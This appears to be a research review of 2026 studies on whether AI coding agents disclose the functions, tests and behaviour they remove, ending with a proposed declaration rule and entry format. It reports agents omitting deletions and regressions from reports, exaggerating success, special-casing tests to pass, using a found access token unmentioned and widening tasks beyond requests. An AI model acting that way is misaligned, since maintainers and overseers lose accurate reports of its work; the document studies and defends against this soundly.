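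The agents and humans also worked in different projects. AIDev's human pull requests come from projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, while the threshold for agents was 100. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) shows how such differences can mislead. Across all pull requests from 391 Java projects, agents and humans changed test code about equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). Among pull requests of the same size within the same project, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high for agents. Pooling the projects hid this difference because agents did more of their work in projects that test less.

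It is therefore unclear whether agents break interfaces less often than people do, but the case for a declaration rule doesn't depend on that comparison. If the 11.3% figure is roughly right, a project that merges ten agent pull requests a day would average about one potential break a day.

### What the "confidence scores" measure

Ferdous and colleagues also conclude that high confidence doesn't guarantee safe code, which they call a "Confidence Trap". Potential breaks appeared in 3.94% of patches with a confidence score of 8, 3.96% of those with a 9 and 3.16% of those with a 10. They treat these scores as the agents' confidence in their own work.

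This is probably a misreading of the dataset. Li and colleagues' documentation doesn't mention any confidence reported by agents. It does list the task labels, which a GPT model assigned automatically, and researchers sometimes have a labelling model rate its own confidence. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026), for example, prompts a model to sort commits into types and rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. AIDev's scores are most likely GPT-4.1-mini's confidence that a label such as "refactor" was correct. If so, they don't measure whether agents know when they have broken something.

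### Refactoring inside other work

A reviewer can at least be suspicious of a commit labelled `refactor`. But agents also restructure code in commits that they describe as something else. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, examined 14,998 agent commits in Java projects with RefactoringMiner, a program that recognises refactorings by comparing syntax trees. It found 51,412 individual refactorings, such as a renamed variable or a method moved to another class. Of these, 36.6% were in commits whose messages didn't announce any refactoring. (Ferdous and colleagues cite a figure of over 53% from this work, but its current text gives 36.6%.)

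The true share is probably higher, because Horikawa and colleagues defined an announcement broadly. They counted any commit message that matched one of 87 patterns, including words beginning with "add", "fix" and "chang". "Fix date parsing" would therefore count as announcing any refactoring in the commit.

Horikawa and colleagues describe unannounced refactoring as sporadic, but their totals suggest that it comes in sizeable batches. Only 1,882 commits without an announcement contained refactoring, and they averaged ten refactorings each. The commits that announced it averaged eight. A few very large commits may have raised either average.

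Most of these edits remove nothing, and some are invisible outside the function they change. But 72.4% of the announced refactorings changed signatures, such as by renaming a method or moving a class, which can break outside callers if the code is public. The paper gives no such breakdown for the unannounced ones. If an agent renames a public method while fixing a bug, the commit message may mention only the fix. These findings may not apply as well to other agents and languages, since Codex wrote 89% of the commits and all were in Java projects.

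### Deleted and weakened tests

Milanese and colleagues provide the best measurement of deleted tests. They analysed 114,134 pull requests merged between January 2025 and April 2026, of which 18,375 showed traces of an agent. Their method matched each test before and after the change, so a test that someone had only renamed or moved didn't count as deleted. They then estimated how often agents and humans would delete at least one test in a typical project, for pull requests of the same size:

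| Where the deletion occurs | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request that changes only tests | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| Mixed pull request: test linked to the changed code | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Mixed pull request: any other test | 4.6% | 7.2% |

A mixed pull request changes both tests and other code. A test is linked if it calls a function that the same pull request adds, changes or deletes, as the test for `export_xml` does in the running example.

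Agents deleted tests less often than humans in all three situations, and the gap was narrowest for linked tests. This fits the idea that agents delete tests mainly when the change requires it and seldom tidy up otherwise, although Milanese and colleagues didn't check whether the tested functions had been removed. Agents may delete too few tests. However, in an estimated 8% to 30% of projects, depending on the situation, agents deleted tests more often than humans.

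These figures cover only merged pull requests, so they leave out deletions that a reviewer refused. A human developer may have deleted some of the tests in the agents' pull requests, because the study counted a pull request as the agent's if an agent took any detectable part in writing it. Many of the deletions were probably legitimate. Earlier research on human developers, which Milanese and colleagues cite, found that when people delete a failing test, it is usually because the code it tested no longer exists. In that case, the deleted test is a useful clue that a function was removed.

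An agent can also weaken a test without deleting it. Milanese and colleagues looked for modified tests that had lost every explicit check, so a wrong result could no longer make them fail. They found 458 among the tests agents modified (0.79%) and 1,658 among those humans modified (0.49%). Most came from a few projects, and some developers or agents may have moved the checks into a shared helper function. Milanese and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about which group weakens tests more. Even a harmless case needs a close look, because the test still appears in the project and still passes.

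### Reverted changes

If agents often removed things that people wanted, maintainers might revert their commits more often than human ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found no consistent difference between agents and humans. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, against 1.6% of human ones. For two other coding agents, the revert rate was 82% lower than for humans (Aider) and 34% higher (OpenHands).

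A low revert rate is weak evidence that agents remove little. Developers may not notice that an agent deleted a feature to clear a defect, and if they do notice, they may rewrite the feature instead of reverting the commit. They also revert commits for many reasons other than removals.

Studies of how long agents' code lasts are even less informative about removals, because they track the lines that agents add and so would miss the deletion of a function like `export_xml`. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 added lines and found that developers didn't modify agents' lines sooner than human-written ones. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes other studies with less favourable results, including one in which agents' code needed corrections at about 1.5 times the rate of human code.

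### How current the figures are

The AIDev agent data that Ferdous and colleagues used ends on 1 August 2025, and the test-deletion data ends in April 2026, so neither covers the models of late 2026. Agents' habits can change quickly. Peng and colleagues found that, over their whole study period, agents supported performance claims with benchmarks less often than humans did (46.1% against 57.2%), but the gap had closed by June 2026. The rates at which agents break interfaces or delete tests may have risen or fallen just as much.

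## How often do agents mention deletions without being asked?

Nobody seems to have directly measured what share of their removals agents declare without being asked. Ferdous and colleagues detected potential breaks in Python pull requests but didn't check whether the descriptions mentioned them. Other researchers have looked for errors and gaps in descriptions and final reports, without separating removals from other omissions. Their findings show that agents' accounts of their work are often incomplete and suggest where undeclared removals are most likely, but not how often they occur.

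### Pull request descriptions

Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from AIDev, the dataset that Ferdous and colleagues also used. They gave each pull request a similarity score from 0 to 1:

*similarity* = 0.3 × *scope* + 0.4 × *file type* + 0.3 × *task type*

Scope measures whether the description is long enough for the amount of code that changed. File type measures whether the agent changed the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. Task type measures whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "refactor" or "bug fix".

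Gong and colleagues treated a score below 0.61 as a sign of high inconsistency, and found 406 pull requests (1.7%) below that threshold. The share ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The true share is probably higher, because the score misses many misaligned descriptions. Two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and judged whether each description matched the code. The score flagged only 55% of the descriptions they considered misaligned (recall 0.548), and about a quarter of its flags were wrong (precision 0.742). If both rates held for the whole dataset, about 550 descriptions (2.4%) would be misaligned. That estimate is rough, because the published rates are consistent with a sample containing only 42 misaligned descriptions, of which the score found 23.

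Even a corrected figure would be of little use for measuring omissions, because the score's file-type component checks only the files that a description mentions. An agent loses no points for deleting a test without mentioning it. In the running example, the description "Refactor export module, clean up" fits the "refactor" label and names no type of file that the agent left unchanged. If that earns full marks for file type and task type, the score is at least 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so it can't fall below 0.61 however much the description leaves out.

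The researchers sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by hand into eight types. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was the phantom change, in which the description claims a change that the code doesn't make. Another 22.0%, or about 95 descriptions, understated the scope by omitting significant changes. Among flawed descriptions of refactorings, understated scope was the most common fault, at 40.5%.

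The 22% and 40% are shares of flawed descriptions, not of all pull requests or refactorings. Gong and colleagues read 974 pull requests, including 374 they added because the score flagged them. The score detects false mentions more easily than omissions, so understated descriptions are probably under-represented. But an omitted change isn't necessarily a removal, and the paper doesn't report how many were.

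Undeclared removals still seem likely in refactorings, because agents' refactorings also had a high rate of potential breaking changes. Nobody has checked whether the refactorings that break things are the ones whose descriptions understate the changes.

Reviewers accepted pull requests less often when the description was highly inconsistent with the changes, but they still accepted most of those from the four agents other than Copilot, taken together. Across all five agents, they accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Copilot lowers the first figure because it wrote 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and only 3.4% of those were accepted. Many of these may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for text announcing that work is about to start. For the other four agents, reviewers accepted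 about 107 of 172 inconsistent pull requests (62%), compared with about 83% of the rest.

### Why high average similarity is weak evidence

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from the same dataset in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*. They compared each pull request's description with its diff, for 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 merged human ones. Their main measures used CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which convert text or code into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The more alike the lists for the description and the diff, the closer the similarity score is to 1. Another measure, TF-IDF, compares the words themselves.

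| Average similarity of description and diff | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, by CodeBERT | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Meaning, by GraphCodeBERT | 0.825 | 0.782 |
| Shared words, by TF-IDF | 0.125 | 0.101 |

Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents' descriptions match their code about as well as human descriptions do, or slightly better. That may be true of the general subject of a change, but it doesn't show that the descriptions mention what the agents deleted.

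One reason is that the researchers removed the plus and minus signs from the diffs before comparing them. Those signs distinguish added lines from deleted ones. Without them, a diff that deletes `export_xml` looks the same as one that adds it, and "Add `export_xml`" could score about as well as "Remove `export_xml`".

The scores also cover whole diffs, so a description that accurately covers most of a large change will closely resemble the diff whether it omits a moved helper function or a deleted feature. Even the worst-matched agent description scored 0.72 on CodeBERT, and Ogenrwot and Businge give no score for descriptions paired with the wrong diff, so it is hard to know how good 0.936 is. Gong and colleagues tried to detect misaligned descriptions with another model of the same general kind. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were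 correct.

Averaging the similarity scores then hides most of the remaining effect of undeclared deletions. Suppose agents failed to mention a deletion in one pull request out of ten, and each omission lowered that pull request's score by 0.05. The average would fall by 0.005, which is less than the gap between agents and humans on CodeBERT.

### Final reports compared with the work

Final reports are easier to check for omissions because the program running the agent logs every action it takes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) matched the claims in the agent's final message to the logged actions in 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model given only the message could reconstruct about a fifth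 of the log, even though it only had to name types of action, such as reading or writing a file.

The 9.4% figure sounds worse than it is, because it mainly reflects how short the reports are. Most actions are routine, such as opening and searching files, and no user wants a list of those. The method also matched each claim to at most one action, so "Removed XML export from eight files" would count as mentioning one edit. A typical session had 59 actions and its report had four claims, so even a perfect report of that length could cover only 7% of the actions.

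When an agent had followed its stated plan, its report tended to match what it had done. When it had departed from the plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. The relationship was fairly strong (a rank correlation of 0.55), but the measure compares only the order of broad action types. If the pattern also holds for content, agents are less likely to report an unplanned deletion than a planned one. For example, an agent that sets out to simplify a module and deletes `export_xml` along the way might report only the simplification.

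In the SWE-chat logs, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich identified 1,148 commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as recursive folder deletions and resets that discard work. They don't give a figure for how many of these commands the final reports mentioned, though the sample would be useful for measuring this.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested what a reader could learn from an agent's reports rather than counting mentions. They had an agent work on 37 bug reports from Python projects and stopped it at four points in each task. At each point, a language model wrote questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and which risks remained. A reader model answered them once from the agent's reports so far and once from the complete record. Over 4,799 questions, it scored 52.0% with the reports and 92.7% with the record. The gap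 persisted at the end of 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed the fix, with scores of 57.1% and 91.9%.

One of the omissions is close to an undeclared breaking change. While working on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent noticed a compatibility risk for sites with certain customised user accounts. Someone who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. The agent's progress reports didn't convey this, so a maintainer relying on them would have had no reason to look for the problem.

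The questions may have favoured details that a supervisor wouldn't need, such as the names of temporary test scripts. Xu and colleagues therefore had two models rate whether each of 200 questions was relevant to supervision. On the 125 that both rated relevant, the gap was still 36.1 points. But the final reports weren't entirely unprompted, because each task ended with an instruction to assess the remaining risk. Without it, they might have contained even less.

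Xu and colleagues also had two people examine 195 of the facts that readers couldn't recover from the reports. By their estimates, the reports didn't mention the fact at all in 34% to 42% of cases, and touched on it without enough detail to answer the question in 55% to 59%. Describing the deletion of a function as "clean up" is similarly vague, so a study that counted such phrases as declarations would overestimate how often agents declare removals. The agents could usually have been more specific, since they answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly.

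### False claims and omissions

Final reports can contain false claims, which are a different failure from omissions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work. It found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not adequately support it.

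In a separate set of 339 unfaithful claims that users had challenged and agents had then corrected or withdrawn, 69.3% exaggerated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed.

A report can be entirely true and still conceal a removal, or declare every removal and still contain a falsehood. Suppose an agent deleted `export_xml` and its test, moved a helper function, and ran no tests:

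| Final report | False claims | Removals left out |
|---|---|---|
| "Moved a private helper to another file." | None | Two |
| "Removed `export_xml` and its test. All tests pass." | One | None |

Under Yang and colleagues' method, the first report would pass and the second would fail, so their 37.24% can't be converted into a rate of undeclared removals. They describe it as a finding about the reports they sampled, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

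Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would give them a reason to leave things out. In one session, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the necessary code. An accurate report would have listed the six finished places and pointed out the unfinished one. Omitting the whole claim would also have removed the error, but it would have told the user less.

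A false claim can hide a removal, as when an agent deletes `export_xml` and then reports that its refactoring "preserves all existing behaviour". Yang and colleagues' categories don't separate such claims from other exaggerations.

### What users complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and kept the 16,118 with clear evidence in the conversation. The model then sorted these episodes into types, and an episode could have more than one type.

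In 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600, the agent misreported the status of its work, usually by announcing success too early. That is roughly one episode for every six sessions. In 10.20%, the agent went beyond what the user asked for. Some agents treated a question as permission to edit the code, while others turned a narrow task into a much wider one. This category could include an unrequested deletion of `export_xml` or an unrequested new feature, but Tang and colleagues' examples of widened tasks are mostly additions.

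The study's main limitation is that it includes only what developers noticed and complained about in the conversation. It misses a deletion if the developer never learns of it, or notices it and restores the function without comment. Undeclared removals are therefore among the problems this method is least able to find. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that problems developers silently worked around are missing.

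The trend over time is also ambiguous. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share involving inaccurate reports rose. Because there were fewer episodes per message, the larger share doesn't show that inaccurate reports became more frequent. Agents' coding may have improved faster than their descriptions of it.

The studies of final reports and complaints shouldn't count as independent confirmations, because they share data. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew on SWE-chat, as did Yang and colleagues, and more than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions also came from it. The developers in SWE-chat volunteered to publish their logs, and 83% of its sessions used Claude Code, so the results may differ for other agents or for companies that keep their code private.

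### Two benchmarks from autumn 2026

In a benchmark, researchers set the tasks and can compare an agent's report with a complete record of what it did. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran 14 combinations of model and agent software on six small tasks, three times each. For one measure, he counted the runs in which an agent claimed that the tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did at least one of these in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the combinations never did.

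An unmentioned destructive command is similar to an undeclared removal, although a command that deletes temporary files removes no functionality. Parikh combined the three faults, so we can't tell how many of the seven runs involved an unmentioned destructive command. The result suggests that silence about destructive actions isn't universal. But with only 18 runs per combination, an agent that commits such a fault in one run out of ten would still have about a 15% chance of committing none.

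The other benchmark contains the clearest documented case of an agent knowing about a loss and not reporting it. For Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, coding agents had to build or improve other agents. One task was to improve an office assistant that summarises meetings, reads contracts and does similar work. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the average score on its practice tasks from 72.8 to 76.5. In its own notes it recorded that four abilities had got worse:

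| Practice task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a meeting | 97 | 0 |
| Working with a spreadsheet | 99 | 5 |
| Reading a contract | 100 | 62 |
| Analysing a system log | 36 | 22 |

Its final report left out all four. For someone who used the assistant to summarise meetings, this was effectively a removal. The average score still improved because gains elsewhere more than offset the losses, so a better average can't replace a declaration.

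Wang and colleagues found this case while checking for false claims. The records contradicted six of 42 final reports on newly built agents and three of 19 on improved agents. All nine claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This might mean that agents that volunteer bad news are more reliable in general, but 21 reports are too few to be confident. The audit also wasn't designed to count omissions, so there could have been others.

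Wang and colleagues also had agents add features to existing products, which is closer to ordinary maintenance. In 14 of 33 such deliveries, the modified product allowed an action it should have refused, such as repeating an operation that must run only once. In some of these cases, the agent may have removed a safeguard. However, for these tasks the researchers audited what the finished product reported about its own actions, not what the coding agent told the person who commissioned it. It is therefore unknown whether the agents disclosed any weakened safeguards.

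### What developers of the models report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran on it. Some of these tests examine how models describe their code. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a review of Anthropic's system card from June 2026, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

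That is a large improvement, and it suggests that findings about agents from early 2026 may already be out of date. Its relevance to removals depends on whether the test counted incomplete summaries as dishonest. The older model's rate is also so high that Anthropic probably chose situations where models are especially likely to misreport. If so, neither figure estimates how often models misreport in everyday work.

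OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that, in agentic coding tasks, the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. A model that does more unrequested work has more to declare, even if its summaries are no less complete than before. Neither this result nor the previous one measures what share of its removals a model mentions.

### How to measure it directly

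Researchers already have most of what they need to measure directly how often agents declare breaking changes. Ferdous and colleagues' tool flagged at least one potential break in about 540 agent pull requests. Someone could take one flagged break from each pull request, read what the agent wrote, and count how many of these breaks the agents declared.

The usual formula for the size of a random sample shows how many cases this would take. For a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, where *p* is the share of breaks that agents declare:

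*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05²

The required sample is largest when *p* is one half, at 385 cases. If agents had declared 231 of those 385 breaks (60%), the true rate would probably lie between 55% and 65%. The existing data would be enough, because even if a quarter of the 540 flags turned out to be moved functions or private code, about 400 would remain.

Two people should read each case independently, because the boundary between a declaration and a vague mention is a matter of judgement. In Xu and colleagues' study, the two annotators agreed only moderately on whether reports mentioned a fact. It would help to agree on categories in advance. For a deleted `export_xml`, they could be:

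| Category | What the agent wrote |
|---|---|
| Declared | "Remove `export_xml`" |
| Hinted at | "Clean up export module" |
| Absent | "Move a private helper" |
| Denied | "No breaking changes" |

Only the first category counts towards completeness. The last needs a separate count because it misleads reviewers the most. The readers should check the commit messages as well as the description, and note which contained the declaration. They should also record whether a person edited the text, and whether the project's rules file or pull request template includes a request to declare breaking changes. Without that information, researchers couldn't separate what agents volunteer from what they disclose on request.

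Some pull requests contain many removals, and one sentence may cover several of them. To count every removal instead of one per pull request, a study could adapt a method from *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*. The paper extracted every deletion of logging code from the agents' recorded edits and matched each to at most one deletion by human developers, based on the affected code and its location, so that no deletion was counted twice. A study of declarations could similarly match each removal to the statement that names it, but would have to let a statement such as "Remove both XML functions" match two removals.

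A sample of interface breaks would leave out deleted tests and internal checks because the detection tool ignores them. Those need their own sample, and agents may declare them at a different rate. Comparing two groups also requires more cases. With 385 agent breaks and 385 human ones, the margin of error for the difference in declaration rates would be about seven percentage points. Because AIDev's agent data is more than a year old, a study of current agents would have to run the detection tool on newer pull requests. At five minutes a case, each of the two readers would need about 32 hours.

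## Does asking for a declaration produce one?

Nobody seems to have asked coding agents to declare their removals and then counted how many they declared. In the closest experiments, researchers asked agents to disclose other things, such as a shortcut or the use of AI. Agents usually disclosed more when asked, but the size of the increase depended on the agent and on how it received the request.

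Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three Claude models programming tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass. In 55 runs, the model passed anyway by adding a special case to its code. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on "what you changed, why, and anything they should know", the models mentioned the special case in all 55 reports. Before that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had not mentioned it in any of their 52 runs, and Haiku 5.5 had mentioned it in two of its three.

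This doesn't show that Sonnet and Opus would have left the shortcut out of a report. Each run ended as soon as the tests passed, so there was no report unless Ghosh requested one, and the two models mostly wrote no text while they worked. In a pilot, Ghosh made a much smaller model attach a report to every submission, and that model hid no failures in 36 runs. Much of the effect may therefore come from requesting any report at all. Still, agents that routinely write a final message do leave things out. In nine runs of an experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), one agent used an access token it had found in the project, and its final message mentioned this in only six of them.

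A shortcut is also easier to report than a removal. The special case was the only reason the tests passed, so the model could hardly have overlooked it, and each task involved a single function, so there was little else to report. An agent that tidies twenty files may delete a validation check without recognising it as a loss. The result of 55 out of 55 suggests that agents will admit what they know they did, but it provides little evidence about removals they haven't noticed.

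### A standing rule to disclose

A project can't question every contributor's agent, so it has to write a rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested a rule similar to a declaration rule, the requirement in some open-source projects that contributors disclose AI help. In about 30 tasks from such projects, four agents had to fix a problem and write a pull request description. The table shows how often they truthfully disclosed the use of AI.

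| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project left as it was | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Rules file mentions that an AI policy exists | 4 of 29 | 9 of 29 | 18 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Rules file quotes the disclosure rule | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Failures corrected after one message naming the broken rule | 17 of 23 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

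When nobody pointed agents to the relevant policy file, they opened it in only 12 of 347 runs across all the kinds of rule in the study. A declaration rule in a contributing guide may therefore never reach the agent, whereas a rules file loads automatically. Agents also need the rule's full wording. Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents, while only mentioning that a policy existed had no effect on two.

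Feedback after the fact worked best, except with GPT-5.3-Codex. When pressed to make a statement, it often named the wrong company as the maker of its model.

Declaring removals is harder to get right than disclosing AI use, because one fixed sentence can disclose AI use in every task, while an agent has to go through its diff to find out what it removed. In that respect, a rule requiring the declaration is closer to other rules Yang and colleagues tested, which required agents to run certain checks before submitting. Quoting those rules barely changed any agent's behavior. But after feedback, agents ran the checks in 58 of the 62 runs where they had skipped them.

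A stricter rule, such as "ask a person before you remove anything", might work less well. Some projects reserve certain steps for humans, and in 37 unprompted runs no agent left such a step to a human. That sample is small, and Dhuri saw more caution when the stakes were obvious, with agents asking for confirmation in 28 of 45 runs where they were tempted to use a destructive command. Deleting `export_xml` during a tidy-up looks far less dangerous than running such a command, so agents may not ask first even if a project relies on them to.

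### How closely agents follow rules files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents generally do what a rules file tells them. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. The files didn't clearly improve the agents' success rate. They raised costs by over 20% on average, partly because agents followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring.

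Agents follow project policies in general less reliably than a simple instruction to use a named tool. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) turned projects' written policies on code conventions, commit structure and documentation into automatic checks, and applied them to agents' work on 500 tasks. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, violated 44.7% of the policies. Compliance with a declaration rule probably falls between these results, because adding a heading to a description is easy but finding everything that belongs under it is harder.

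Agents can also interpret the same rule differently. Dhuri gave four agents the same 278-word rules file and had them extend small web services. One line required an "idempotency key" for any operation that might be retried. Callers supply this code so that the server can recognise a repeated request. Another line required agents to implement exactly what the task specified. The two lines conflicted because the tasks didn't specify keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests differed by less than 2.5 percentage points from their scores without the file. Codex CLI required keys where the task hadn't specified them, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

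In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, and its messages mentioned the new key. The messages didn't say that the task didn't require the key, so the service would refuse anyone who called it as the task described. The 11 steps come from only four small projects, so they can't establish how often this happens, but they show that an agent can describe a change accurately without identifying it as a problem for users. A declaration rule should therefore define a breaking change by its effect on existing use, with examples, rather than assume that every agent understands the term the same way.

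Dhuri concludes that a rules file is advice, not a control. Two other results that Dhuri cites support adding an automatic check. In *ContextCov* (2026), Sharma turned the instructions in rules files into checks that run outside the model, and compliance reached 88.3%, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. McMillan's study of 1,650 Claude Code sessions found that agents became less likely to comply as they wrote more functions in a session. That finding was exploratory, and Dhuri's own test for this effect was inconclusive. If the effect is real, it would make a declaration rule less reliable, because agents read the rule at the start of a session and have to apply it at the end.

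### Do agents already use the commit format?

Agents often write commit messages in the Conventional Commits format. Robbes and colleagues sampled 790 commits by Claude Code and found that 513 (65%) began with one of the format's standard types. They suggest that agents may be imitating the project's earlier messages or their training data, or following instructions.

By comparison, *ComBeautify* (Raj, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) found the format in 35.9% of the 2025 commits to 6,500 popular projects, up from 16.3% in 2017. The difference doesn't prove that Claude Code is better than people at following the format, because it was used more in young projects and TypeScript was the most common language in the sample. TypeScript projects follow the format more than projects in any other language Raj and colleagues examined.

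Neither study counted breaking-change markers. Robbes and colleagues extracted only the first line of each message, which would miss every `BREAKING CHANGE:` footer, and they give no figure for exclamation marks. Raj and colleagues describe breaking changes as relatively rare but give no number. So agents can follow the format well, but it is unclear whether they use its breaking-change markers, the only part that matters here.

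Agents can only mark the breaking changes they recognise. Raj and colleagues removed the breaking-change markers from commits and had two models judge which commits were breaking. Gemini 2.0 was right 83.25% of the time, and a smaller model that they had trained for the task was right 88% of the time. The data contained three ordinary commits for every breaking one, so a model that always answered "not breaking" would have been right about 75% of the time. Current models may do better, since Gemini 2.0 is several generations old.

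### Where to put the rule

A project can ask for a declaration in the prompt, a rules file, a pull request template or a commit hook, which is a program that version control software runs whenever someone makes a commit.

| Place | When it takes effect | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | At the start of a task, or as a last question | Nothing, though a last question usually gets an answer |
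| Rules file | At the start of every session | Nothing |
| Pull request template | When someone drafts the description | Nothing, though an empty section is easy to see |
| Commit hook | At each commit | That the message has the required parts in the right form |

A prompt can be very effective. Sonnet took the shortcut in 22 of Ghosh's 60 tasks, but in only one when the prompt included "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." However, someone has to remember to write the prompt. A company that runs its own agents can send a closing question automatically, but a public project can't control what its contributors type.

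A pull request template is useless if the agent writes a description from scratch. This seems to be a common worry. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found that 24.2% of popular projects whose rules files cover pull request descriptions told agents to use the template. A template also doesn't help when a task ends without a pull request.

Only the commit hook can block a commit. An agent can skip a local hook with the `--no-verify` option, so the project should run the same check on its server before anyone merges the change. Many projects already check format this way. Raj and colleagues counted 46,849 repositories that use one popular tool to check that pull requests follow Conventional Commits.

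A format checker verifies only that a breaking-change marker is well formed. It accepts `refactor(export): clean up` on a commit that deletes `export_xml`, because the marker is optional. It also accepts `BREAKING CHANGE: export_json is gone` when `export_json` is still there. Testing whether a declaration is true or complete requires comparing it with the code.

The most promising arrangement puts the full rule in the rules file and a heading for it in the template, and has the server reject any pull request that lacks the section. The rejection message can name the missing section, much like the feedback that worked best for Yang and colleagues.

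### A rule and an entry format

Few projects seem to have a rule like this to copy. Zarzycki found a rules file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular projects. The most common requirement was a test plan among files with rules about pull request descriptions (27.2%), and the Conventional Commits format among those with rules about commit messages (36.7%). None of the requirements Zarzycki singles out concerns removals or breaking changes, although the full list is longer.

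A usable rule might read as follows. Nobody has tested this wording.

```
Removals and breaking changes

A prompt can ask the agent to go through its whole diff before finishing and list anything the software could do or check before and can't now, including functions, options, private features, validation and tests. It can also ask the agent to list any existing use that now fails or gives a different result because of changes such as new required parameters, changed defaults or renamed functions.

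The agent should list removals and breaking changes in the pull request description and in its final report, under the heading "Removals and breaking changes". Each item should have five fields. "What" gives the exact name and what no longer works, and "Why" gives the reason for the change. "Requested by" quotes the request, or says "not requested". "Affected" names who or what relies on the item, or says "unknown". "Replacement" gives what to use instead, or says "none".

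If there is nothing to list, write "None". Do not leave the
section out. Many people who rely on it will not read the diff.
```

The last sentence gives a reason, which 74.0% of the instructions in Zarzycki's census lack. A reason may help an agent decide cases the examples don't cover, such as a changed error message.

For the pull request that simplified the export module, the section would contain three entries:

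The agent removed `export_xml` and its test because nothing else in the project calls `export_xml`. The library can no longer write XML, and there is no replacement. The task was to "simplify the export module", and nobody requested the removal. It affects programs that import `export_xml`, but the number of those programs is unknown.

`export_csv` now requires the `encoding` parameter because this change removes the code that guessed the encoding. The change was not requested. Calls that leave out `encoding` now fail, but they will work if they pass it explicitly.

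What:         Dates now default to YYYY-MM-DD, not DD/MM/YYYY.
Why:          All exporters now share one format.
Requested by: Not requested.
Affected:     Programs that read the exported dates. No error appears.
Replacement:  Set the old date format explicitly.
```

"What" is the essential field because it gives the exact name, which a reviewer can look up in the diff. "Requested by" is for a reviewer who never saw the original request, and three answers of "not requested" are a good reason to talk to the user before merging. A quotation from the request is better than "yes" in that field, because the reader can judge whether "simplify the export module" covers removing XML.

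"Affected" is the hardest field for an agent to fill in, because it can usually see only its own project. The rule therefore allows "unknown". Without that option, an agent might invent an answer, just as GPT-5.3-Codex named the wrong company when it had to disclose its maker.

This format is too long for a trivial change, but most changes remove nothing and need only one word.

#### Why "None" is better than silence

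If a description doesn't mention removals, there may have been none, or the agent may not have checked. An agent that writes "None" explicitly claims that nothing was removed. How much this helps depends on how often agents write it falsely.

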